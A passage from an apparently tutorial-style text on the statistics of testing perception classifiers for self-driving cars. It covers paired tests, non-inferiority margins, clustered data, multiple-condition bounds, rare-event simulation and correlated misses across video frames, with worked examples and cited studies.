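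Suppose a team tests new software against old on 100 images of pedestrians. The new version alone misses three images and the old version alone misses one. The exact p-value is 0.63, so the team reports no significant difference. But Tango's interval for the difference in miss rates runs from 2.8 points better to 7.6 points worse. An increase of 7 points would be disastrous for a classifier that used to miss 1% of pedestrians, and this test can't rule it out. Smaller tests are more likely to produce non-significant results, so treating such results as evidence of equal safety rewards teams for testing less.

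A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the new software. The team first chooses a margin δ, the largest increase in the miss rate that it would accept. The starting hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least that much, and the data have to refute it:

starting hypothesis: *p*(new) − *p*(old) ≥ δ; claim: *p*(new) − *p*(old) < δ.

The simplest way to run the test is to calculate Tango's 95% interval and accept the new version only if the upper end is below δ. The risk of wrongly accepting a version that is worse by exactly δ is then about 2.5%. Hengelbrock and colleagues describe an equivalent test by Nam, now the standard for planning such studies. Its test statistic is the distance between the observed difference and the margin δ, divided by the standard error that would apply if the true difference were exactly δ. With a margin of zero, Nam's test reduces to the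 large-sample McNemar test.

If the old and new versions each miss 1% of images, including 0.5% that the other catches, a team using Nam's method needs about 1,100 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the new version's miss rate is less than one percentage point higher. For a margin of half a point, the team needs about 3,600 pairs. If it runs 1,100 pairs, and the new version misses six images that the old one catches and catches five that the old one misses, the upper end of the interval for the difference in miss rates is 0.8 points. The new version therefore passes with a one-point margin but fails with a half-point margin.

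The team has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it could always pick a number just above the upper end of the interval. The margin also has to suit the miss rate. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* set a margin of five percentage points in advance for sensitivity, the share of cancers found. The same margin would let a pedestrian classifier's miss rate rise from 1% to 6%, and even a one-point margin would let it double to 2%.

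Small losses can also accumulate over a series of updates. If each version's miss rate is 0.5 points higher than the last, each may pass a test that allows a one-point loss, but after six updates the miss rate has risen by three points. Comparing every new version with the same reference version prevents this. The reference must itself be safe, because otherwise an unsafe new version could pass.

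### Several pairs from one scene

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If a team runs each scene several times by day and several times at night, the pairs aren't independent, for the same reason that repeated trials on one scene aren't.

An invented test runs each of 20 scenes ten times by day and ten times at night. In one scene, the classifier misses the pedestrian on all ten night runs and none of the day runs. In another it misses four times, all at night, and in a third it misses twice, both by day. It never misses in the other 17. Pairing each day run with a night run of the same scene gives 14 pairs with a miss only at night and two with a miss only by day, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.004. But ten of those 14 pairs come from one scene, and a different choice of scenes could easily have left it out.

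The usual correction works with scenes. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compared patients' answers to many questions with their relatives' answers, uses a version by Durkalski and colleagues. For each scene *s* with *n*ₛ pairs, it calculates *D*ₛ = (*h*ₛ − *e*ₛ)/*n*ₛ, the difference between the scene's two miss rates. The test statistic is then

χ² = (sum of *D*ₛ)² / (sum of *D*ₛ²),

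which the tester compares with the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. In the example, the differences are 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, and the rest are zero. The statistic is 1.2² / (1 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 1.2, so p = 0.27. The apparent effect of darkness is well within what chance could produce.

This method also doesn't require the team to match each day run of a scene with a particular night run, because *D*ₛ depends only on the number of misses in each condition. Any such matching would be arbitrary, and plain McNemar can give different answers depending on which one the team chooses.

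The chi-squared approximation is poor when only a few scenes show any difference. A permutation test avoids this approximation. If darkness had no effect, swapping the day and night labels of a whole scene would not change the probability of the results. The three scenes with a difference allow eight combinations of swaps, and four of them produce a total difference at least as far from zero as the observed one, so p = 0.5. The team can calculate a confidence interval by bootstrapping whole scenes, keeping each scene's day and night runs together.

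Other fields with the same problem also group their data by the largest shared unit. The breast-screening study grouped cases read by the same two radiologists and used a related correction by Obuchowski. *Real-Time AI-Based ACR TI-RADS Classification of Thyroid Nodules on the Ultrasound Console* compared an AI system with an expert panel and added up the disagreements within each patient before running the statistical test. For planning, Düvel and Kopiez divide the total number of pairs by a factor between 1 and the number of pairs per person, which serves the same purpose as the design effect. A team that needs 587 independent pairs may therefore need up to 587 scenes, however often it repeats each one.

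### Workers near and far from an excavator

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, used image pairs to find out why vision-language models raise so many false alarms on construction sites. Each pair started from a real photograph of a worker and an excavator. Software removed every worker, then pasted the same cut-out worker near the machine in one image and far from it in the other. The models had to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE". There were 355 pairs, although the study's counts of pairs that passed screening add up to 351.

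The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were as follows.

| | Far worker: SAFE (right) | Far worker: HAZARD (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Near worker: HAZARD (right) | 47 | 253 |
| Near worker: SAFE (wrong) | 45 | 10 |

The model reported a hazard in 84.5% of the near images, a miss rate of 15.5%, and in 74.1% of the far images. Its answers differed between the two images in 57 pairs. In 47 of these it reported a hazard only in the near image, and in the other ten only in the far image. McNemar's exact test on these counts gives a p-value below one in a million, and Tango's interval for the difference in the share of "HAZARD" answers is 6.5 to 14.7 points. The worker's position clearly affects the answer, but the model got both images right in only 13% of pairs, so a classifier can be nearly useless even when the p-value is tiny.

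A third version of each scene, with no worker, helps to explain the false alarms. Qwen answered "HAZARD" for 11% of these images, compared with 76% of the images with the worker far from the machine when it generated answers freely. Adding a worker anywhere in the picture affected its answers much more than moving the worker towards the machine.

The other model, InternVL3.5-8B, output "HAZARD" for all 710 images, so there were no discordant pairs for McNemar's test to use. But its internal score for "HAZARD" was higher for the near image in 73% of pairs. When a classifier provides a score, comparing scores within pairs can reveal an effect that doesn't appear in the yes-or-no answers.

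The pairing holds the background, the machine and the worker's appearance fixed, and keeps the worker at about the same height in the picture so that the far worker doesn't look further from the camera. It doesn't control how easily the model detects the worker. When Zhou asked Qwen directly whether a worker was visible, the answer was yes for 69% of near images but only 55% of far ones. Some of the correct "SAFE" answers may therefore have occurred because Qwen failed to detect the worker. Distance in the picture is also only a rough guide to distance on the ground.

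Editing the images might also have caused the false alarms, so the study included 140 unedited photographs, each showing a worker and an excavator. Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 in which the worker was too close and 62 of the 70 in which the worker was not, so the false alarms were not caused by the editing.

### Three models on the same road images

*BD-HazardVLM* (Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models on the same 500 images of roads in Bangladesh. For each image, the model had to identify the main type of hazard, classify the danger as immediate or still developing, and rate its severity. The study scored each answer as right or wrong and compared the models in pairs with exact McNemar tests, then applied the Holm correction, which raises p-values to account for multiple comparisons.

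Two of the comparisons between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B have the same gap in accuracy but very different p-values.

| Task | Qwen | InternVL | Gap | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hazard | 38.2% | 35.0% | 3.2 points | 0.101 |
| Timing of the danger | 9.2% | 12.4% | 3.2 points | 0.005 |

In both tasks the gap is 16 images out of 500, so the difference in p-values must come from the number of discordant pairs. The study doesn't report those numbers, but *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) shows that a paired table can be rebuilt from its totals and p-value. The p-values imply that on the type of hazard, Qwen alone was right on about 50 images and InternVL alone on about 34. On timing, InternVL alone was right on about 23 and Qwen alone on about seven. A lead of 16 could plausibly be due to chance among 84 discordant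 pairs, but is hard to explain that way among 30. The approximate 95% intervals for the gap are −0.4 to 6.8 points for the type of hazard and 1.1 to 5.3 points for timing. Reporting both discordant counts would let readers calculate these intervals directly.

A significant difference in overall accuracy can also favour the model that misses more dangerous cases. InternVL rated severity correctly for 61.2% of images and the third model, MiniCPM-V-4.6, for 49.8%, a significant difference (p < 0.001). But InternVL recognised none of the 58 high-severity cases, while MiniCPM recognised 13. All 13 are therefore discordant pairs in MiniCPM's favour, and the exact test on a 13–0 split gives p = 0.0002. MiniCPM also rated too many harmless scenes as severe, so it isn't simply the better model, but a claim about misses has to be tested on the pairs in which the danger is present.

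Maruf and colleagues gave all three models the same images, task instructions and reference labels, but to fit the available memory they ran Qwen at 4-bit precision, InternVL at 8-bit and MiniCPM at 16-bit. Each model also processed the images in its own way, and MiniCPM could retry once if its answer was in the wrong format. The tests therefore compare three particular configurations, and small gaps between them might change if all three ran at full precision.

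### Emergency lights off and on

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied whether flashing lights could help explain 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They fitted emergency lights to an ordinary Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and then 15 seconds with them on. They then ran several widely used detectors on every frame. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but three detectors' scores fluctuated with the lights on and at times fell below 0.4, low enough for many systems to discard the detection. One of these three also had scores below 0.4 on footage from other driver-assistance cameras and a phone, recorded for 30 seconds with the lights off and 30 seconds with them on.

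This design keeps the car, the camera and the background the same. However, the lights were always off first, so anything else that changed during the recording, such as the camera's exposure or the daylight, would look like an effect of the lights. Such a change is unlikely to explain the result, because in a recording with blue lights, the detectors' confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. A light sensor pointed at the lamps measured the same rhythm, which a slow drift in exposure or daylight wouldn't produce.

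The evidence is much weaker on how often the problem occurs. At the Tesla camera's 36 frames a second, each half of the recording contains 540 frames, but they all show one car in one place. It would therefore be badly wrong to match each frame with the lights on to one with them off and run McNemar's test on the 540 pairs. Feldman and colleagues report the scores without a paired test. Filming one car with eight cameras gives eight pairs for a claim about cameras, but only one for a claim about emergency vehicles.

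The lights and the surroundings also matter. With a set of blue lights, the detector Faster R-CNN found the car in 90% of frames even at a threshold of 0.9. With a red and blue set, its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames. In another series, a phone filmed a Ford Fiesta from five metres away as daylight faded, once with the lights off and once with them on. With the lights on, the detector's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness, so neither counts as a miss at a threshold of 0.5.

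The detectors were public, not the software in the Tesla, so the results can't show what caused the crashes. To estimate how much flashing lights raise the miss rate, a team would need many different vehicles and locations. It would fix the threshold in advance and score each approach once with the lights off and once with them on, choosing the order at random for each vehicle and location. If no vehicle or location appeared twice, each vehicle at its location would be one pair in McNemar's table.

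## Testing many classes and conditions

A vehicle has to recognise many *classes*, such as adults, children, cyclists and stopped vehicles, by day, at night and in rain. The classifier's average miss rate across all of them can meet a safety limit even if it fails badly on one class, especially if that class makes up little of the test. In this invented test, the limit is a miss rate of 1%.

| Class | Trials | Misses | Measured miss rate | 95% upper bound |
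|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on foot | 6,000 | 18 | 0.3% | 0.44% |
| Cyclists | 2,500 | 10 | 0.4% | 0.68% |
| Children | 1,400 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.94% |
| Wheelchair users | 100 | 8 | 8% | 14% |
| Total | 10,000 | 43 | 0.43% | 0.55% |

The total passes easily, although the classifier missed 8 of the 100 wheelchair users. The total would still have passed, with an upper bound of 0.96%, if the classifier had missed 45 of them. Reporting a separate bound for each class reveals the high miss rate for wheelchair users, but each class then needs enough trials of its own. Even with no misses in 100 trials, the upper bound for wheelchair users would be 3.0%.

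### Bounds that all hold at once

Suppose a team reports 95% upper bounds on the miss rate for 20 conditions, using independent data for each. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, an average of one in the 20 will be too low. The chance that at least one is too low is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the accepted risk by the number of bounds. With an accepted risk of 5% and 20 conditions, each bound gets a risk of 5%/20 = 0.25%, so it is computed at 99.75% confidence. The chance that at least one of the 20 bounds is wrong is then at most 5%, even if the conditions share scenes or faults. The next table gives the number of trials needed for zero-miss tests of a 1% limit. The last row could represent 12 classes, each tested in six conditions.

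| Number of bounds | Trials for each, uncorrected | Trials for each, corrected | Total, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| 5 | 299 | 459 | 2,295 |
| 20 | 299 | 597 | 11,940 |
| 72 | 299 | 724 | 52,128 |

Correcting for 72 bounds instead of one multiplies the trials per bound by only 2.4, while the need to test 72 combinations separately multiplies the total by 72.

Whether a team needs the correction depends on its claim. If the team will approve the classifier only when all 20 conditions pass, uncorrected tests are enough, because a classifier with one bad condition is approved only if that condition passes by luck, which has a chance of at most 5%. But if the team plans to let the car drive in whichever conditions pass, it needs the correction, because each bad condition has its own chance of passing by luck.

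As with the braking scenarios, good classifiers can often fail when they must pass in every condition. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.1% in each of 20 conditions has only a 0.3% chance of passing them all if each test requires zero misses in 299 trials. That chance rises to 85% if each test allows up to three misses in 773 trials.

### What Autoware's 84 passes show

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the open-source self-driving software Autoware in simulation on 14 driving situations, rather like a human driving test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, give run-by-run results from a newer round of testing, which had 783 scenes, each run three times. Autoware fails a situation if any run in it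 ends in a collision. It passed six of the 14 situations.

| Situation | Scenes | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Person crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78 of 99 (78.8%) |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane | 51 | 109 of 153 (71.2%) |
| Another vehicle turns left across the car's path | 99 | 165 of 297 (55.6%) |
| Car joins a roundabout | 40 | 8 of 120 (6.7%) |
| Person crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 of 150 |
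| Stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0 of 252 |

The team bypassed the recognition software and gave Autoware the true position of everything around it, so these collisions came from how it predicted, planned and braked, not from classifier misses. The same statistical questions still apply. About 22% of runs across all 14 situations ended in a collision, but that overall rate doesn't represent the rate at the crosswalk or on the open road.

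The 99 runs with a person crossing away from a crosswalk covered 33 scenes, each run three times. Every scene had the same outcome all three times, so the runs give only as much information as 33 trials. Autoware hit the person in 26 scenes and avoided a collision in seven. In five of those seven, the car reached the crossing point first, so it gave way in only two of the 33 scenes. The exact 95% confidence interval for the collision rate, 26 in 33, is 61% to 91%.

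For the partly blocked lane, Autoware passed all 84 scenes. If these were a random sample of such situations, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/84), or 3.5%. Counting all 252 runs would lower the bound to 1.2%, but the car made the same decision to stop or drive past in all three runs of each scene, so 84 is the safer sample size. If the bounds for all 14 situations have to hold together, the Bonferroni correction raises the 3.5% to 6.5%.

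However, the team chose the scenes to cover a range of angles and positions of the stopped vehicle, rather than sampling them at random. The result therefore shows that Autoware can handle those 84 layouts, but it doesn't give a collision rate for real streets. It also doesn't show that Autoware would detect the vehicle. In 28 of the scenes the car drove past without stopping, and in the tightest it left a gap of about 25 cm. The test excluded errors in the vehicle's estimated position, and an error of that size could turn the pass into a collision.

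A perfect score may also not hold for another version of the software or the test. Autoware joined the roundabout safely in all 40 scenes in the 2025 results, but collided in four of 40 in the 2026 results. When other vehicles cut in, it failed in 14 of 46 scenes in the 2025 results and in none of 36 in the 2026 results.

### The worst-looking condition

Teams pay most attention to the condition with the highest measured miss rate. That measurement usually overstates the condition's true miss rate, because the worst result often reflects bad luck as well as difficulty. Suppose a test has 20 conditions with 200 trials each, and the true miss rate is 2% in all of them. The average condition will have four misses, but the worst will have about eight, a measured rate of 4%. If the team retests that condition with new scenes, the rate will probably fall to about 2% without any change to the software,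 so an engineer who had just installed a fix would be likely to credit it for the drop.

The condition with the lowest measured miss rate tends to look better than it is. In the same test, there is an 85% chance that at least one condition will have a measured rate of 0.5% or lower. Teams should therefore use new trials to estimate the miss rate of any condition they picked for its results. Selection matters much less when the differences between conditions are large. Chance can't explain the range from 0% to 79% in Autoware's results, although it could easily have decided which of the two worst situations came last.

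A *hierarchical model* corrects for this luck. It treats the conditions' miss rates as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the data, and then pulls each condition's measured rate towards the average. If the common distribution is Beta(*a*, *b*), a condition with *x* misses in *n* trials gets the estimate

(*x* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*).

The sum *a* + *b* acts like the number of extra trials that the other conditions add to each condition's estimate. It is larger when the conditions have more similar miss rates. Estimates for conditions with few trials move most toward the shared mean.

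Suppose the miss rates in 19 well-tested conditions fit a Beta(2, 198) distribution, which has a mean of 1%. The team has run only 30 trials in snow, with no misses. Those trials alone give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the miss rate in snow. The hierarchical model gives a bound of 2.1%, but almost all of the reduction comes from the other conditions, since the model would have given 2.4% before any trials in snow. The 2.1% bound is reasonable if snow resembles the other conditions, but 30 trials can't establish that it does.

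If the classifier misses four of 20 pedestrians in low sun, the measured rate is 20%, with an exact 95% interval of 6% to 44%. The hierarchical estimate is (4 + 2)/(20 + 200), or 2.7%, which is below the whole interval. If the true rate were 1%, four or more misses in 20 trials would happen about once in 23,000 tests. Low sun therefore almost certainly doesn't belong with the other conditions, and grouping it with them understates a real defect.

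A distribution with a heavier tail would pull the estimates for extreme conditions less strongly toward the average. The simplest protection is to publish each condition's own count and exact bound next to the hierarchical estimate, and to run more trials wherever the two disagree. Hierarchical estimates are useful for deciding which conditions to investigate next and for adding up risk over many conditions, but they are a poor basis for approving a condition that has few trials of its own.

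### Weighting the results to match the road

Test sets usually contain far more night, rain and unusual pedestrians than real driving does, because otherwise there would be too few trials in these conditions. The pooled miss rate then describes the test set. To describe the road, the tester weights each condition's miss rate *p*ₖ by *w*ₖ, that condition's share of real encounters:

road miss rate = Σ *w*ₖ × *p*ₖ, with variance Σ *w*ₖ² × *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)/*n*ₖ.

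The following shares and miss rates are invented, with 1,000 trials in each condition.

| | Clear day | Clear night | Heavy rain at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Measured miss rate | 0.2% | 1% | 6% |

The pooled miss rate is 2.4%, but the weighted rate is 0.41%, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. That is only slightly more than the 0.12 points expected from 3,000 trials drawn in proportion to how often each condition occurs on the road. The tester also gets a good estimate for heavy rain, which would have had only about 30 trials in a proportional test.

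The weights also need evidence, because changing them changes the result. If heavy rain at night made up 3% of encounters, with clear days reduced to match, the weighted miss rate would rise to 0.53%. Each weight has to be a condition's share of encounters with the class in question. Using its share of miles driven can be misleading, because fewer people walk in heavy rain.

Distance from the camera needs the same treatment. Theodoridis and colleagues tested small vision-language models on pedestrians 5 to 50 metres away. Most models' accuracy at telling whether a pedestrian was present fell almost linearly with distance. The models rarely reported people in empty scenes, so nearly all the errors were misses. Human volunteers stayed accurate at long range in the simulated images, so the pedestrians were usually visible. Ovis2-2B, the best small model on this question in the simulated images,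 scored 71.5% with no false alarms. This implies an average miss rate of about 29% over the six distances, or 33% if the score counts the empty scenes as a seventh group.

The simulated set has 180 pedestrian images at each distance, but the real set has 31 at 5 metres and 660 at 30 metres. Suppose a classifier's miss rate rises by one percentage point per metre, from 5% at 5 metres to 50% at 50 metres. Its pooled miss rate would be 25.8% on the simulated images and 30.5% on the real ones, only because the real set has fewer people close by. Theodoridis and colleagues avoid this by giving every distance equal weight, but the average then relies heavily on the smallest group. For this hypothetical classifier, the 31 images at 5 metres would contribute 43% of the average's variance.

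Equal weights make models easier to compare, but they don't match the conditions a moving car meets. If the classifier misses an object at 50 metres, there may be time for a later frame to correct the error, but at 5 metres there usually isn't.

### Dividing a fixed number of trials

A team with a fixed budget has to decide how many trials each condition gets. If it wants the most precise estimate of total expected harm, the best number for condition *k* is proportional to

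*w*ₖ × *h*ₖ × √(*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)),

where *w*ₖ is the share of encounters, *h*ₖ is the expected harm from one miss and the square root measures how much single trials vary. In the three-condition example, assume that a miss does three times as much harm on a clear night as by day, and ten times as much in heavy rain at night. The table divides 3,000 trials in four ways.

| Rule | Clear day | Clear night | Heavy rain at night |
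|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| By exposure | 2,400 | 570 | 30 |
| By exposure and variation | 1,880 | 995 | 125 |
| By exposure, variation and harm | 923 | 1,464 | 613 |

The formula depends on miss rates that the team doesn't know yet, so the team has to estimate them from a pilot or from results with earlier software. If the pilot has no misses in some condition, the estimate is *p*ₖ = 0 and the formula assigns no further trials there, however small the pilot was. Using the pilot's upper bound for *p*ₖ avoids this and assigns more trials to the conditions the team knows least about.

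The formula is also designed only for the total. If each condition has to meet its own limit, the team should first reserve enough trials to test each one, such as 299 per condition for a zero-miss test of a 1% limit, and then use the formula to allocate the rest.

Putting nearly all the trials into rare conditions would be a mistake. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Miss rates are low in ordinary conditions, but vehicles encounter these conditions so often that they can still account for most of the harm.

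### Simulating rare events

Some failures are so rare that even a large simulation would hardly ever produce one. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and weights each result to undo the change. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a simulated run *x* under realistic conditions and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulation, known as the proposal. After *n* runs,

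probability of the event ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *I*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the event happened in run *i* and 0 if it didn't. This is the weighting by condition again, applied to single runs.

If a pedestrian steps out without looking in one approach out of 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in a fifth of these cases, the probability of a collision is 2 in 100,000 per approach. Estimating this probability with a standard error of a fifth of its value would take about 1.25 million ordinary simulation runs. If the simulation instead makes the pedestrian step out in half of all runs, each collision gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and about 225 runs give the same precision.

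The saving depends on knowing which approaches are dangerous. Suppose the car also has a hidden fault that causes a collision in one of every 100,000 approaches in which the pedestrian stays on the pavement. The true collision probability is then about 3 in 100,000. The altered simulation includes only about 112 approaches in which the pedestrian stays on the pavement, so roughly 899 tests out of 900 will miss the fault and give an estimate near 2 in 100,000, with a misleadingly small standard error. In the remaining test, one collision with a weight of 2 will push the estimate to almost 1%, about 300 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all of them are too low.

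Liu and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate Autoware's crash rate in simulated town traffic. At each moment, their program picked the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and made its dangerous manoeuvres up to 3,000 times as likely, with a cap on the resulting probability. To correct for this, they weighted each run by the product, over all steps, of the original probability divided by the altered one. They simulated about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours. The estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, compared with about 3 per million miles for human drivers in Michigan.

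With a crash rate that high, ordinary simulation would also have worked, since about 33,000 miles would produce 100 crashes. A car as safe as a human driver would take 33 million miles to produce that many, so importance sampling would be far more valuable.

The estimate also depends on the simulator's assumptions. Without Autoware, the simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real 3.00. But the team had tuned the simulated drivers' lapses of attention to match Michigan's crash data, so the agreement is not independent evidence of realism. The program used a model of a human driver, not Autoware, to identify dangerous manoeuvres, so it may rarely create situations that are hard only for Autoware. The test also gave Autoware true positions, so the 3.01 includes no crashes caused by failing to recognise something.

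*Multilevel splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. To estimate how often a car hits a pedestrian, the tester might first measure how often the gap falls below 5 metres, then how often it falls below 2 metres in the runs that got within 5, and so on down to contact. The product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of a collision. At each stage, the program drops the runs that didn't get close enough, copies the others and continues the copies with fresh random behaviour.

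If splitting uses six stages and one run in ten gets through each, the estimated probability of failure is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, and in the ideal case where the copies are independent, the standard error is about 23% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision. Splitting requires a score that measures how close a run is to failure, such as the gap or the detector's confidence. If the classifier loses a pedestrian without any earlier drop in confidence, passing the stages doesn't bring a run closer to that failure.

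A rare-event method is hard to check because the true probability is usually unknown. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested several methods on language models small enough for the true probability to be measured. The event was a model ranking a particular word or symbol first when given random input. Its probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured using about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. The rarest events were expected to occur only about four times in that many inputs, so their measured probabilities are uncertain by about half.

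Two importance sampling methods often found no input that triggered the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. A third method recombined parts of the model's internal signals as if they were independent. It avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. Splitting came closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more between targets. It also relied on a fitted distribution of the internal signals, and where that distribution had the wrong tails, some estimates were far too low.

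Splitting did best or tied for best when the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, the method that overestimated did best. A safety team would often prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

These models had at most four layers and received unrelated random words, so the ranking may not carry over to a vehicle's classifier. The zeros are still a reason for caution in any test that uses importance sampling. The rule of three doesn't apply to a weighted simulation without failures, because the failures may lie in situations that the proposal distribution rarely produces. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and advise against treating them as certified bounds.

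## From missed frames to missed encounters

A moving car gets many images of the same pedestrian and only has to recognise the pedestrian in time to stop. A classifier that misses 10% of frames may therefore miss almost no pedestrians, or it may miss 10% of them. The result depends on how the missed frames are spread over the encounters, which the miss rate per frame doesn't measure.

### The last point at which braking works

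Xu, Blanchet and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Reliability of Object Detection Algorithms for Automated Driving Perception Tasks*, use a simple formula for the distance a car needs to stop:

*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *t* × *v*,

where *v* is the speed, *a* the deceleration and *t* the delay before braking starts. They set the delay at 0.1 seconds and the deceleration at 3.92 m/s² for normal braking and 6.86 m/s² for emergency braking. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, normal braking takes 24.6 metres and the delay adds 1.4, so the car must recognise the pedestrian at least 26 metres away.

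| Speed | Deadline, normal braking | Deadline, emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 26 m | 15 m |
| 80 km/h | 65 m | 38 m |
| 100 km/h | 101 m | 59 m |

Suppose a detector can first pick out a pedestrian at 40 metres and processes ten frames a second. At 50 km/h the car moves 1.39 metres between frames, so the detector gets ten useful frames between 40 and 26 metres. At 100 km/h it gets none, because even emergency braking would have to start before the pedestrian is within range. The detector's miss rate at shorter distances then doesn't affect whether the car can stop in time.

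The 0.1-second delay is optimistic. At 50 km/h, another half second, perhaps spent waiting for more detections, would move the deadline 7 metres further out. At the 40 km/h of AAA's 2025 test, the formula puts the deadline at 17 metres for normal braking and 10 for emergency braking. The Chevrolet Malibu's night warnings came 9 to 15 metres from the dummy, all too late for normal braking.

### Two limits on the same ten frames

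Vaicenavicius and colleagues analyse a simplified car that brakes after a detection in a single frame, so it fails only if the classifier misses in every useful frame. Let *p* be the miss rate per frame and *k* the number of useful frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing in all of them is *p*^*k*. If they are fully dependent, the classifier misses in either every frame or none, and the chance is *p*.

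With a miss rate of 10% and ten frames, independence gives one missed encounter in ten billion, and full dependence gives one in ten.

The upper limit holds however misses in different frames depend on each other. A classifier that misses every frame also misses the last one, so the missed-encounter rate can't be higher than the miss rate in the last useful frame, or in any other single position. If a team tests one frame from just before the deadline in each of 2,995 independent encounters, and the classifier misses none, the missed-encounter rate for this kind of car is below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

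The team has to choose the position in advance, because picking the one with the lowest measured miss rate afterwards would favour a lucky result. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest drawing a random frame from each approach instead, which is safe because the average miss rate is never lower than the minimum. The draw must not depend on what the sensors reported.

They use the lower limit only to argue that a car is unsafe. They expect errors in neighbouring frames to occur together, so independence is the best case a team can reasonably hope for. Suppose the miss rate is at least 60% in every frame and the car meets one obstacle per 100 km. If we allow for one extra frame in the interval, the car misses at least 0.6^11, or 0.36%, of obstacles. It therefore has at least 3.6 collisions per 100,000 km, which is too many if the target is fewer than one.

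### Why misses come in runs

Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same picture. If a parked van hides a pedestrian's legs in one frame, it probably hides them in the next, and low sun or an unusual coat won't have changed either. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) also assumes that a detector's errors repeat when its inputs are very similar.

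Sometimes a run of missed frames lasts for the whole encounter. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes simulated drives with Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. In one, Apollo hit a deer that it had failed to detect the entire time, and more frames of the deer would not have helped.

Flashing lights produce a different pattern. At 36 frames a second, the swings in confidence that Feldman and colleagues recorded repeat about every 28 frames. If a detector lost the vehicle for a fifth of each cycle, it would miss five or six frames in a row and then recover. These misses are clustered, but they would be unlikely to make a car miss a whole encounter unless it had very little time.

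In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) assume that frames are strongly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre and nearly uncorrelated after ten metres. They call this assumption ad hoc. At 50 km/h, the ten useful frames cover only 14 metres, so they may provide little more evidence than one or two independent frames.

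### Estimating the clustering

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, represent runs of misses with a two-state *Markov chain*. In each frame the classifier is either detecting the object or missing it, and the chance of a miss depends only on the frame before. If *r* is the chance that another miss follows a miss, then

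average run = 1/(1 − *r*) frames, and chance of missing all *k* frames = *p* × *r*^(*k* − 1).

The next table keeps the miss rate at 10% per frame and changes only the average run.

| Average run of missed frames | *r* | Chance of missing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (independent) | 0.10 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 in 5,120 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1 in 75 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1 in 16 |

The tester estimates *r* as the share of missed frames that are followed by another miss in the same encounter. The final frame of each encounter doesn't count, because nobody knows whether the run of misses would have continued. If 200 of the remaining 250 missed frames are followed by another miss, the estimate of *r* is 0.8.

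The chain assumes that every run is equally likely to end at each step, and this can be badly wrong. In another invented example, the classifier never recognises the pedestrian in 5% of encounters, and in the other 95% it independently misses 5.3% of frames. The overall miss rate is again 10% per frame. The estimate of *r* would be about 0.53, which implies one missed encounter in about 3,200, whereas the true rate is one in 20.

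The frames in this example have a high intraclass correlation, as repeated runs of one scene do, but a team could not tell from the correlation alone that the classifier can never detect some pedestrians. The team should therefore compare the number of encounters that the classifier missed completely with the number that the chain predicts. If the observed number is much higher, the chain is the wrong model, and the team should look at what those encounters have in common.

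### Long gaps and short ones

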